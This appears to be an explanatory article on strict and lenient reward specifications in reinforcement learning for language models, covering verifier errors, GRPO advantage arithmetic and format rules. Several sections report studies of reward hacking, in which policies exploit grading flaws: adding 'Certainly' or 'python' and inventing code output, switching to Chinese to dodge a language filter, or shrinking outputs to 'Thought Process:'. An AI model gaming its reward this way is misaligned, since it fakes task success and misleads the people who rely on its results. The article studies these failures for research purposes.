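# Strict and lenient reward specifications in reinforcement learning for language models

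## What a reward specification is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the *reward*, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models that can already write fluent text, mostly to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work where someone can state what counts as success. The *reward specification* is the full set of rules that turns a response into a reward: the format the response must have, where the answer must appear, which answers count as equivalent to the correct one, and how many points each of these is worth. The model learns whatever behaviour earned a high reward, whether or not the people who wrote the rules intended it.

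In a round of training, the trainer picks a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model in training, usually called the *policy*, writes several complete responses to it, called *rollouts*, which differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. A *verifier*, the program or model that applies the specification, scores every rollout. An update then slightly changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the next round begins with the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 responses to each problem, or about 5.3 million graded responses in total, far more than people could have read.

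### One answer through the grading chain

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for people who write verifiers, divides grading into four steps: extract the answer from the response, convert it to a comparable form, compare it with the *reference solution* (the answer known to be correct), and turn the verdict into a reward. A format check often comes first. Someone has to decide how much variation to allow at each of these steps.

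Suppose a problem asks how much money a theatre takes in by selling 450 tickets at 24 dollars each. The reference solution is 10800. The policy multiplies correctly and ends its response with four hash marks followed by "10,800.", including the full stop. The hash marks follow a convention for GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. XTuner, an open-source training library, includes a GSM8K grader short enough to follow by hand.

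The grader searches for four hash marks, a space and a number. The theatre answer contains this pattern and passes. A response without it gets zero, even if the arithmetic is correct. A response with a dollar sign before the number also gets zero, because the pattern doesn't allow one. A later line of the code deletes dollar signs, but the response has already failed by then.

The same search also extracts the answer. Its pattern accepts digits, commas and points, so it captures "10,800." including the full stop. XTuner's file contains a second mode, called "flexible", which needs no hash marks and takes the last number near the end of the response. That mode would find the answer when a response omitted the marker. But it would also extract 3 from a response that ended "enough to pay the cast for 3 weeks", and it would credit a response that gave the wrong total if 10800 were the last number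 in it.

Normalisation then removes differences that should not matter. XTuner's strict mode deletes the comma, which leaves "10800." The flexible mode deletes nothing, so it would reject "10,800" even without the full stop, while the strict mode would accept it. Deleting too much can make different answers match. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* contains a fallback routine, used when its symbolic comparison is missing or fails, that removes every comma and so treats the pair "1,2" as equal to the number "12".

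XTuner accepts an answer only if its string is identical to the reference, so it rejects a correct answer written as "10800." when the reference is "10800". Other verifiers have the same weakness. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four common mathematical verifiers on rewritten correct answers and found expressions that passed on their own but failed when followed by a full stop. A more lenient comparison reads both strings as numbers and allows a small difference, so the full stop would no longer matter. But it can also accept wrong answers. One of the verifiers in Xin's audit allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, which is enough to accept 10,801 in place of 10,800, though for answers below 10,000 the same rule rejects any response that is off by one. NVIDIA's sample code sets the tolerance at one part in a million, so it accepts off-by-one errors only for answers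 of a million or more.

The documentation of verl, another training library, has two different scoring scales for GSM8K. *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for the right format alone and 0 for a wrong format, while *Quickstart* gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Designers also disagree on whether to reward format at all. DeepSeek-AI gave it the same weight as accuracy, whereas Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, rewarded only the answer. Under XTuner's default settings, the theatre response scores 0, although only a full stop is wrong.

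### Errors of the verifier and errors of the specification

A *strict* rule rejects whatever it cannot confirm, while a *lenient* rule accepts many forms of an answer and so risks accepting errors. A *false negative* is a correct response that the verifier rejects, such as the theatre answer, and a *false positive* is a wrong response that it rewards, such as 10,801.

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong responses that the verifier rewards, and the false negative rate as the share of correct responses that it rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, a verifier with a low false positive rate can still reward many wrong responses early in training, when most responses are wrong. If a policy gets 10 responses in 100 right, a false positive rate of 10% means that the verifier rewards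 9 wrong responses and at most 10 correct ones. At least 47% of the rewards then go to wrong responses, even though the verifier rejects 90% of wrong responses.

Strictness generally produces false negatives and leniency produces false positives, but a verifier can be strict in some respects and lenient in others. For example, XTuner's flexible mode is lenient about where the answer appears but strict about commas. Errors of the same kind can also affect training differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response that a policy can learn to produce or avoid.

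A verifier can also apply its rules correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose a rollout makes two mistakes in the multiplication that cancel out, and it arrives at 10800. The reward is right if the designer wanted correct final answers, but if the designer wanted sound reasoning, Gupta and Joshi would count it as a false positive. Better parsing would not catch the problem, because the verifier's rules don't cover the reasoning. Their survey gives a purer example in Lean, a program that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement but not whether that statement expresses the problem its author had in mind.

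A wrong reference solution does similar damage. If a typing error puts 10080 in the answer key, an accurate comparison will fail every correct rollout. Even carefully prepared data contains such errors. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a data set labelled by well-trained annotators, are wrong.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward without doing what the designer intended. A policy can do this through the verifier's false positives or a gap in the specification. It doesn't need to plan this and only has to produce such a response occasionally by chance, because the update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

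### How the update uses the scores

DeepSeek-AI trained its model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version of the algorithm every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so the decisive step of a calculation and the punctuation after it receive equal credit.

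If four of eight rollouts have reward 1 and the other four have reward 0, the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Normalizing the rewards gives (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for the rollouts with reward 1 and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for the others.

Now let all four of those rewarded rollouts be correct, and let the verifier reject one of them over a full stop. Three rewards remain, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The rejected rollout goes from +1 to −0.77, so training now pushes the policy away from a correct solution. The three surviving rollouts rise to +1.29. The same formula gives the other cases for a group of eight:

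| Rollouts with reward 1 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with reward 1 | Advantage with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

As the row with a single reward shows, one false positive on a problem the policy cannot yet solve gives a wrong rollout an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. With an accurate verifier, the group would not have changed the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 10 and 0 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. In a group with no correct answer, a format bonus of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as a full point.

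When all the rewards in a group are equal, each of them equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, and a small constant in the denominator avoids the division by zero. All advantages come out at 0 and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general statement for rewards of 1 and 0. If k of the G rollouts earn a reward, the update from that prompt is

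g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s̄₊ is the average direction of parameter change that makes the rewarded rollouts more likely, s̄₋ is the same for the unrewarded ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The proof covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the usual limits on step size. The update is strongest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous. Bay and Yearick describe the two sets of rollouts as correct and incorrect responses, but the verifier determines which rollouts belong to each. The update therefore favours whatever separates accepted from rejected responses, which may be sound arithmetic or a missing full stop.

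Unanimous groups are common. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no update. With groups of 64, 17% still would give none. The model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, and at those rates no group size would produce an update.

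An overly strict rule can turn a useful prompt into one from which the policy usually learns nothing. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and the specification rewards only correctness. In a group of eight responses, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time. If the specification also demands a format that the policy produces in only one response in twenty, and format and correctness are independent, the chance of a reward drops to 2.5%. About 82% of groups then consist of eight zeros, and the policy learns neither the mathematics nor the format from them.

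### The origin of verifiable rewards

Before these automatic checks became common, developers mostly trained language models on the scores of a *reward model*, a neural network trained on people's preferences to predict which response they would like better. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) kept that training objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. They named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and presented it as a simpler form of earlier work, which had trained models on feedback from running code or on mathematical answers alone. Their roughly 30,000 prompts combined mathematics problems with instructions that a program can check. The GSM8K score of the smaller of their two main models, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

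*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach popular two months later. Training with rule-based rewards alone raised one version of the model from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. A fixed program that compares a number with an answer key seemed to avoid this problem, since the policy is rewarded only for producing the right number. Hu and colleagues wrote that their minimal reward "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". Gupta and Joshi found the same confidence in other work, including an earlier survey which argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

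That argument covers only what the program checks, and problems appeared early. Lambert and colleagues reported overoptimisation in the paper that named RLVR. When they weakened the penalty that holds the policy close to its starting point, the policy drifted further and its average score across all evaluations usually fell. Earlier in 2024, Shao and colleagues had observed that training algorithms treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can ensure that it always is.

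## Which grading errors a model learns to exploit

Every practical verifier makes errors. Some only slow training, while others lead the policy to stop solving the task. Random errors are the easiest to analyse because the policy cannot make them more or less likely.

### How much signal survives random errors

Let r* be the true reward of a response, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the reward that the verifier gives it. Write α for the false positive rate and β for the false negative rate. A wrong response then earns α on average, and a correct one earns 1 − β. A single line covers both cases:

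E[r | r*] = α + J r*, with J = 1 − α − β

Here E[r | r*] is the average observed reward of responses whose true reward is r*. J, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the average observed reward of correct responses minus that of wrong responses. A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a verifier that rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones has a negative J. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant α and leaves a signal proportional to J.

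Consider two verifiers with J = 0.6. The strict one rejects 40% of correct responses and never rewards a wrong one. The lenient one accepts every correct response and also rewards 40% of the wrong ones. Correct responses earn 0.6 more than wrong ones under both. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and here the two verifiers differ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong responses by

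J / σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all responses that earn a reward. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, the strict verifier rewards 12% of its responses and the lenient one rewards 52%. The formula then gives these gaps:

| Verifier | Average reward, correct / wrong | Advantage gap at 20% accuracy | Advantage gap at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (J = 1) | 1 / 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
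| Strict (J = 0.6) | 0.6 / 0 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Lenient (J = 0.6) | 1 / 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.85 |

At equal J, which kind of grading error does more harm depends on how good the policy already is. The strict verifier separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply on problems the policy seldom solves, while the lenient verifier does so on problems the policy usually solves. The two are equally sharp at 50% accuracy.

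Rad and colleagues put this gap into an equation for the probability p that the policy answers a problem wrongly:

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps. The equation describes the average course of training with large groups and small steps. Since every other factor is positive, the sign of J alone decides the direction. With positive J, wrong answers die out. At J = 0 the policy drifts, and with negative J wrong answers take over.

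To test this, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. Two passes through the training data raised this to 20.8% with unflipped verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, the model's score fell to 0.16%.

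Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that grading errors change how fast the policy learns but not its final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm that final accuracy is unaffected, since the noisy runs still trailed the clean one when training stopped. The prediction also assumes that training includes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, the same theory predicts that final accuracy depends on J, so longer training would not recover all the accuracy lost to grading errors.

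At J = 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% accuracy with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives. The formula J/σ predicts a difference in this direction for a policy that is usually wrong. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The difference should be smaller in the groups of eight that the team used, because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct responses would leave 73% of groups without any reward at that accuracy, and so without an update. Rad and colleagues link the result to their predictions for late training, but those predictions favour a verifier without false negatives, which did worse here.

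### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

In other experiments, models tolerated even more grading errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics with 40% of the rewards flipped, which leaves J at only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with about 75% with accurate rewards. Training failed when 50% of the rewards were flipped, which makes J zero.

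In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, and it still peaked above 70%. Most of the gain on this benchmark evidently did not depend on accurate grading, so the first experiment's score of 72% can't show that a noisy verifier teaches mathematics nearly as well as a clean one. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in Lv and colleagues' work, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

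Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied how grading errors are distributed within a group of responses. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a prompt came up, there was a probability p that they inverted every test result for all 16 responses. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the test score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0% for every p they tried up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell sharply at 40% and above. These margins are uncertain because they used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

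The arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Inverting a whole group turns every advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A

and 1 − 2p is J when both error rates equal p. An inverted group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction, but as long as p stays below one half, the accurate groups outweigh it. Errors that strike responses one at a time are different, because they scramble the ranking inside a group. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4% when the errors hit single responses and 89.1% when they hit whole groups, though only two runs stand behind the lower number.

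The same experiments can't show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. In a further series, Plesner and colleagues set the two rates separately but still applied each kind of error to the whole group. If a group receives only false negatives, every response scores 0, and if it receives only false positives, every response scores 1. Neither case produces an update, so swapping the two rates changes nothing.

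Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead and reached the opposite conclusion about tolerance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the reference solutions. These came from a published set, which they first had to clean because about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Earlier reports that models learn well from completely wrong labels had relied on the uncleaned set.

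A policy trained on 12,769 truly wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems than one trained on correct labels. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The policy also earned 149% more reward during training than on the clean data, because it already tended to give the wrong answers that were labeled correct. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". With several attempts per problem, the policy solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

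On each of these mislabelled problems J is negative, because the verifier never rewards the correct answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that the policy will stop producing the correct answer to that problem. Yet on new problems the policy did not collapse, and only did worse than one trained on clean labels. Their equation models each problem separately, so it doesn't describe what the policy carries over from one problem to another. Memorising a wrong answer to one problem brings no reward on the next, whereas a habit such as boxing the answer helps on every problem.

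Naturally occurring mistakes in answer keys did similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. An algorithm that adjusts the update for known error rates did not consistently close this gap.

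Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of results by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. When grades are flipped independently at random, the errors largely cancel over many updates. A wrong reference solution biases the updates in the same direction every time the problem comes up, and the effect is strongest when the solution matches a mistake the policy already makes.

### Triggers that delay, stall or ruin training

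A systematic false positive can give the policy one trick that earns reward on every problem, which random flips and a wrong answer key do not. Plesner and colleagues saw something like this when they had a language model predict whether each test would pass instead of running the tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then declined, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one approved more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of their errors harmed training.

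*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* starts with a perfect verifier and adds one known error at a time. The task is to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact check takes very little compute, so the researchers could record the *oracle reward*, the score that an accurate verifier would give, alongside the faulty reward used for training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 problems per step.

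Each systematic error had a *trigger*, the property of a response that sets it off. The false-negative rules rejected correct answers that contained a common mathematical bracket, or that were in English. The false-positive rules accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true sum, or any response that contained a particular word. Afterwards the team tested the policies on 500 new problems:

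| Error added to the verifier | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that contain the bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

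Random errors mostly produced what the researchers call *delay*, where learning is slower but ends up near the clean result. The two rows with random errors both have J = 0.5, but false positives harmed Qwen more and false negatives harmed OLMo more. Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm at equal J therefore does not hold in general.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning, but the policy can learn to avoid what triggers them. Once it stopped using the bracket that triggered rejections, it received an accurate signal. The most extreme test rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. At first this verifier rejected almost every correct answer, but the few that passed were enough for the policy to start learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. Both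 then improved at arithmetic, but each had also acquired an unwanted habit. If a verifier rejects every answer to one type of problem, the policy cannot avoid rejection and receives no useful signal on those problems.

With the tolerance rule, accuracy rose at first and then stopped well below the clean result, which the researchers call a *plateau*. By about step 50 nearly every wrong response fell within the tolerance and earned a reward. Whole groups then scored 1, so the reward no longer favored exact answers over close ones.

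The team then halved the tolerance by accepting errors on only one side of the true sum. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, yet it trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. A likely reason is that it rewards biased guesses. Suppose the true sum is 1,000 and the verifier accepts answers up to 10% off. If it accepts 900 to 1,100, a policy that can't compute the sum exactly does best when its guesses center on 1,000. Accepting only 1,000 to 1,100 moves that best center to about 1,050, so training teaches the policy to overestimate.

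The two trigger words led to very different results, although under both rules a response could earn full reward by adding one word and leaving its reasoning otherwise unchanged. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word, reasoned mostly correctly, and reached a plateau. With "python", it began to write Python-like code and then made up the output, since it couldn't run code. Its accuracy fell almost to zero, which the researchers call *collapse*.

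### Predicting the outcome from conditional advantage

The difference between the two words lies in the company they keep. A model that writes "python" is probably about to produce code, and code that nobody runs is a poor way to add decimals. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* measures such associations with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over all responses yᵢ in S_t

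S_t is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, |S_t| is their number, and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage response yᵢ would get from an accurate verifier. The value is positive when responses with the trigger are better than average for their prompts and negative when they are worse.

In a group of eight responses with four correct, an accurate verifier would give each correct response an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one −1. Suppose four of the eight contain the trigger. If three of the four with the trigger are correct, the conditional advantage is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. If only one is correct, it is −0.5.

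Now suppose a faulty verifier rewards every correct response and every response with the trigger. When the conditional advantage is +0.5, it rewards five responses. Those with the trigger get an advantage of +0.77 each, and those without it average −0.77. When the conditional advantage is −0.5, it rewards seven responses. Those with the trigger get +0.38 each, and those without it average −0.38. In both cases the update makes the trigger more common. If this continues until every response contains the trigger, and such responses stay as accurate as they were, accuracy rises from 50% to 75% when the conditional advantage is positive and falls to 25% when it is negative. The verifier then rewards every response, so training can no longer improve the policy in either case.

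Whether a model learns to exploit a grading error also depends on how often the trigger occurs at the start of training. When the trigger is rare, most rewards go to correct responses without it, and training makes those responses more common. A rare trigger that tends to accompany wrong answers therefore becomes rarer before the policy can learn to exploit it, while one that accompanies correct answers spreads along with them.

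The team tested this with three-word phrases, which are tied more closely to one behaviour than single words are. From 9,216 sampled responses they picked phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and they trained a separate OLMo policy for each of 51 phrases. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase that earned a reward | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
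|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one is initially twice as frequent as the other. The policy ignored "let me verify" and learned arithmetic about as well as with an accurate verifier. With "reason step by", it kept repeating the instructions from its prompt and never gave an answer.

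How often a model produces an exploitable output before training also explains why the same verifier can be harmless for one model and ruinous for another. In a repeat of the "python" experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word during training, so the faulty rule never applied and the model learned normally. The tolerance rule harmed this model more than the others because it could already produce nearly correct answers, and its accuracy declined at most tolerances.

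Exploitation also depends on how often the verifier rewards the trigger. When it rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but no longer ended in complete collapse. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with an accurate verifier. At that rate, a wrong response containing the trigger earned an average reward of only 0.5, less than a policy can earn by solving most of the problems.

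To use conditional advantage as a forecasting tool, a designer has to suspect a trigger before measuring it and needs accurate verdicts on a sample of responses. The sample can come from the untrained model, so the measurement takes far fewer resources than a training run. However, the evidence for the pattern is limited to one run per phrase, and some runs stopped early because collapsing policies wrote very long responses.

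### Occasional use of an accurate verifier

An accurate check may be impractical to run on every response but feasible occasionally, so the team alternated between the faulty verifier and the perfect one. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough that learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. For the errors that had caused collapse, occasional use of the perfect verifier only slowed the collapse somewhat. Preventing it required the perfect verifier at every second step.

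In most of these runs, the policy learned to combine correct reasoning with the trigger, the word or habit that the faulty verifier rewarded. Eventually the faulty verifier rewarded every response, so all advantages on the faulty steps were zero and the policy learned only from the accurate steps. Final accuracy was good because of the accurate steps, but the policy's responses still contained the trigger.

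### Error structure and error rate across studies

The evidence for delay, plateau and collapse comes from a single arithmetic task with planted grading errors. The outcomes recurred in three repetitions with different random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. But real verifiers may have many weaknesses at once, and these can interact. When the researchers combined the rule against English with the reward for "Certainly", OLMo collapsed, but Qwen switched to Chinese, which suppressed the English trigger word, and its training was only delayed.

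Gupta and Joshi asked whether the distinction between random and systematic errors holds up across the 58 studies in their survey. They conclude that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome to expect, and its rate determines how severe that outcome is. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed and the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. In one set of experiments, the drop ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points.

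The survey also describes systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit. Some of these, such as wrong answer keys, gradually reduce accuracy, while others do little harm. In one study, for example, incomplete program tests produced false positives that raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged. False positives don't increase during training if the policy has no habit it can learn that reliably produces them.

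Natural verifiers have also produced collapses like the one with "python". In one surveyed case, a language-model judge approved responses merely because they opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". Such cases support the conclusion outside the arithmetic task, but the evidence is still narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, most tasks were mathematical, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. A policy can exploit an error only if it already occasionally produces outputs that trigger it, so the choice of model affects which errors are dangerous, and results from one family may not carry over to another.

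## Choosing a strict, lenient or absent format rule

A verifier has to find the answer in a response before checking it, so nearly every specification calls for some format. Often the policy must write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. Depending on the rule, a correct answer in the wrong format can lose all of its reward, a few points or nothing. Some researchers have found that a strict rule ruined training, while others have found that a strict rule was necessary.

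### Gates, bonuses and penalties

A format rule can be a *gate*, which gives credit for a correct answer only if the format is right. It can also be a *bonus*, which adds points for the right format, or a *penalty*, which subtracts points for the wrong one.

A reward with no format bonus can still enforce a format rule. Hu and colleagues gave no points for format, but their program reads only the text between the answer tags, so the tags act as a gate, and a correct answer outside them earns 0. A format rule is absent only if the program searches the whole response for the answer.

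Many designs mix these elements. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 points for the right format and a further point for a correct answer, but checks the answer only if the format is right. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a bonus for putting the reasoning inside tags, while its accuracy reward for mathematics looks for the final answer in a specified place, such as a box. A response can therefore earn the accuracy reward without the reasoning tags, but may not earn it without the box.

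The designer also has to define the right format, usually as a regular expression, a pattern that a program searches for in text. Here are two patterns for the theatre problem, whose answer is 10800:

```
Strict:  ^[^<]*<answer>([0-9]+)</answer>$
Loose:   <answer>(.*?)</answer>
```

The strict pattern has to fit the whole response. It allows some text without a less-than sign, then the opening tag, digits only, the closing tag and nothing more. The loose pattern finds the first pair of answer tags anywhere in the response and takes whatever stands between them on that line. Suppose the policy writes:

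```
450 x 24 = 10800, so they take in <answer>10800</answer> dollars.
```

The loose pattern extracts 10800. The strict pattern rejects the response because there is a word after the closing tag. It would also reject any solution that used a less-than sign in its reasoning, which the designer probably didn't intend. But the loose pattern accepts "10800 or 10080" between the tags, so the comparison step has to handle the hedged answer.

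A rule can also be strict without rejecting the response. The format reward in *Guided-RLVR* (2026) checks for the reasoning and answer tags, deducts for text after them, and is combined with correctness in a weighted sum. Under such a rule, the word "dollars" would take away only part of the theatre answer's reward.

### How a penalty can reinforce a wrong answer

Suppose a policy has not yet learned the format. In a group of eight responses, one is right and formatted, one is wrong but formatted, three are right but unformatted, and three are wrong and unformatted. The specification gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for any response in the wrong format. The rewards are then 1, 0 and six times −1, with a mean of −0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.696. The advantages are

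(1 + 0.625) / 0.696 = +2.33 for the right, formatted response,

(0 + 0.625) / 0.696 = +0.90 for the wrong, formatted response,

(−1 + 0.625) / 0.696 = −0.54 for each of the other six.

The update makes a wrong answer more likely and three right answers less likely. Other rules treat the same eight responses very differently:

| Rule | Right, formatted (1) | Wrong, formatted (1) | Right, unformatted (3) | Wrong, unformatted (3) |
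|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format rule | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Gate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Gate, plus 0.1 for format | +2.63 | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Separate bonus of 0.1 | +1.15 | −0.85 | +0.95 | −1.05 |
| Separate bonus of 1 | +1.89 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Penalty of −1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

With a separate format bonus, the program rewards right answers even in unformatted responses and adds points for following the format. If the bonus is small, all four right answers keep a positive advantage. If it is as large as the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer that follows the format earns as much as a right answer that doesn't.

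A penalty and a gate with a bonus are the same rule with a different zero point. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and turns the levels 1, 0 and −1 into 2, 1 and 0, which is a gate with a bonus of 1. The rule's effect depends on how much a policy gains by formatting a wrong answer, compared with how much more it gains by getting the answer right.

That gives a simple test for the size of a penalty. Let formatted responses earn 1 or 0 and unformatted ones −c. In a group with k right, formatted responses and u unformatted ones, the mean reward is (k − uc) / G. A wrong, formatted response earns 0, so it has a positive advantage whenever the mean is negative, which happens when

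c > k / u

In the example, k is 1 and u is 6, so any penalty above 0.17 reinforces the wrong answer. Once the policy has mostly learned the format, a typical group might contain three right, formatted responses and two unformatted ones, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 to have the same effect. The same rule can therefore reinforce wrong answers early in training and be harmless later, provided the policy learns the format.

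### Conflicting results with strict rules

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this penalty in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten *base models*, which had been trained to continue text but not separately trained to follow instructions, on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also trained two of the models with a reward of −1 whenever the response broke a required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box.

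With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer responses early in training without getting more answers right, and then collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. When the reward depended only on correctness, Llama's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6 to 22.0 and Qwen's from 40.3 to 55.2.

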